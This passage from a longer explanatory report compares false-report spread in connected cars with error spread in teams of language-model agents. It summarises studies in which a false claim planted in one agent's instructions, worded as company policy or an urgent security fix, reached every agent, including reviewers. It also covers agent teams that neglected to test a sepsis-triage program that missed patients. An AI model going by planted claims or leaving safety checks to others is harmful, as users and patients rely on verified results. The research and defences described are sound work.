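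When agents depend on each other's actions, a false report can also lead to true ones. If the second car brakes because of a false message, it truthfully reports to the third that it is braking. The third car then has to brake even if it knows the original message was false, so a record of each report's source would help the second car but not the third. Similarly, at Überlingen, the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev followed its advisory to climb.

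The safest gap is one that lets the follower stop in time using only its own sensors. If its radar can detect braking in 0.4 seconds, a gap of just over 8 metres at this speed is enough even if no message arrives, provided the two cars can brake equally hard. The message then makes the ride smoother but isn't needed to prevent a crash.

### Error spread among language-model agents

Teams of language models combine these routes, because each agent reads what others have written and builds on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false claim spreads through such a team. Let s be the probability that an agent has adopted the error, and s₁, s₂ and so on the probabilities for the agents whose messages it reads. In the next round the agent's probability becomes

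(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

The first part is the chance that the agent already had the error and kept it, where δ is the chance of dropping it in one round. The second part is the chance that the agent didn't have the error and picked it up from at least one of the others, where β is the chance of picking it up from one agent that has it. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one message containing the error adopts it 37% of the time, and an agent that reads four adopts it 84% of the time. In the model, each message has an independent chance of passing on the error, even if all four repeat one source.

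When few agents have the error, the model predicts that it will spread if

βρ > δ

The spectral radius ρ measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. If five agents all read each other, every route can continue in four ways, so ρ = 4. If one hub exchanges messages with four workers, a route can continue in four ways from the hub but only one way from a worker. The number of routes then quadruples every two steps, so ρ = 2.

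Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to runs with five agents and five rounds, repeated 20 times for each network. How they linked the agents determines the values of ρ below.

| Network | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
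| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 or at least 1 | 0 or at least 0.85 | 82% |

The growth condition fails on the one-way chain. Each agent reads only the one before it, so every route ends at the fifth agent and ρ is zero. When ρ is zero, the condition predicts no growth however easily agents pick up the error, yet 92% of the agents ended up with it.

The reason is that ρ describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires loops. A chain has no loops, but an error can still pass through it once from end to end. If only the agent at the head of the chain starts with the error, then after one round an average of 0.995 + 0.92, or about 1.9, agents have it. The model predicts that the error will eventually die out, but at a rate of 0.5% per round, the first agent's probability of still having it takes about 140 rounds to halve. For a one-way chain, the probability that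 the error passes every link is a better guide than ρ. Here the error passes all four links at the first attempt with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%, and agents that resist at first are exposed again in the next round.

The fitted numbers also measure something narrower than belief, because the "error" in these runs was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained that exact codeword. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of real attacks, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords.

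Their other experiments used meaningful claims. In one, they planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and ran six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent adopted the claim, including those assigned to review the work. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. In two frameworks with a central hub, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, but one planted at a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

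The wording of a false claim also affected whether it corrupted the final result. A bare claim usually failed, but when the researchers presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. Such phrases are as easy to fake as the safety labels described earlier.

### A filter that blocks false claims

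Xie and colleagues built a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on supported claims and sends contradicted ones back to the sender for rewriting. In its fastest mode, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning, and in its strictest mode, it looks up every uncertain claim.

The filter kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs in the fastest mode and 94% in the strictest. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the claim. In the worst combination, the fastest mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. Having agents review their own messages instead worked in 32% of runs.

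The defence had to block suspect claims to be effective. A version that only detected them protected 3% of runs, compared with 2% for no defence at all. A rival method that judged whole messages blocked too much. It kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result, because it replaced entire messages with a placeholder and left the next agent with nothing to work with.

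The filter took on average 150 seconds per successful run in its fastest mode and 218 in its strictest, compared with 92 for self-review. Those times may be acceptable for a team writing software, but a car at the crossing has a few tenths of a second to respond.

### When later agents correct the error

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a revised answer. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims (0 is best and 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

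The team also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected 35% of them, made another 19% less wrong, left 21% unchanged, and made 7% worse. It also deleted 11%, and introduced errors into or needlessly removed another 4% that had been true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so part of the improvement came from leaving claims out.

Some of the fall in scores also came from changing models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, always went first in the main experiment, and that Llama-3-70B, which had the best, always went third. A separate test varied the order, which helps separate the effect of revision from that of changing models. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 to 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it went first. Revision therefore seems to account for a little over half of the fall.

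These results are consistent with those of Xie and colleagues. A model asked about photosynthesis can compare an earlier answer with what it already knows, but a model told that a data source has moved usually knows nothing that would contradict the claim. The approaching car is like the second model, because it can't see behind the truck. Jamshidi and colleagues note that they didn't test deliberately misleading inputs.

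### When each agent leaves the check to another

Agents may not try to catch an error even when they could. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely (*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

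In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmer agents that all ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two less capable models.

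Another language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the differences caused the gap, because they observed the behaviour and did not assign it. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same differences accounted for only 16% of a smaller gap, which could have been due to chance.

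A team can be less likely than a single agent to check something. Suppose a single agent would test a program 90% of the time, but each of eight agents does so only 10% of the time because it regards the task as someone else's. The chance that at least one of them tests it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Cars that share perception data could have the same problem if each car's designers assumed that another car had already checked a report.

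Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, a slightly larger gain than from using a single agent. The safety lead alone added 26 points on that task but had almost no effect on the news task. The document worked differently, making agents more cautious without making them test more.

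### What containment costs

Every way of containing a false report gives up some of what the agents gained by acting together.

| Measure | Cost in speed or coordination | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Longer messages and time to compare them | A lie from the original source |
| Expiry times | True reports lapse and need repeating | Harm done before the report expires |
| Wider margins | Fewer cars per lane, or slower work | Errors larger than the margin |
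| Fewer links | Slower warnings and fewer witnesses | Errors that enter at a hub or pass down a chain |
| A named checker | Others wait for the checker | Errors the checker can't detect |

An expiry time has to run from the original measurement. If each relay restarts the clock, a false report can circulate forever. Under the European rules described earlier, a sender may repeat its report of a known pedestrian only every half second, so a shorter expiry time would drop true reports between updates. With a limit of one second, a car at 50 km/h could drive 14 metres on a false report. When a report expires, the car should go back to its prior, because an expired pedestrian report doesn't mean the crossing is clear.

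Having each agent forget the error separately is much less effective than giving all copies a shared expiry time. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted, the forgetting rate δ can't exceed 1, but the spread rate βρ is 1.34 for the hub network and 1.48 when every agent reads every other. Even if every agent forgot the error after each round, they would pick it up from one another faster than they lost it. A shared expiry time avoids this because all the copies lapse together.

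Wider gaps between cars work whatever the reason for the false message, but they reduce how many cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at 20 metres per second carries 4,800 an hour with gaps of 10 metres and 2,880 with gaps of 20, a loss of 40%. The wider gap is just enough for a follower that needs a full second to notice braking, but the follower that accelerated on a false message would need 27 metres. Designers can avoid needing those extra metres by letting messages slow a car but never speed it up, as in the planner that Qu and colleagues tested.

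Cutting links makes sense mainly around a hub. Elsewhere it may cut off the one honest agent that could have contradicted the false report, and it slows true warnings. A warning that passes through four relays at a tenth of a second each arrives 0.4 seconds later than one sent directly, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in that time.

Having one designated agent check claims takes less work than having every agent check everything, but the checker becomes a hub, and a false claim that starts at a hub can reach every agent. Letting the checker reject claims is safer than having every agent adopt whatever it approves, though its power to reject also needs limits. At the crossing, the checker should be able to overrule a report that the way is clear and make the car slow down, but it should not be able to dismiss a report of a pedestrian without evidence of its own.
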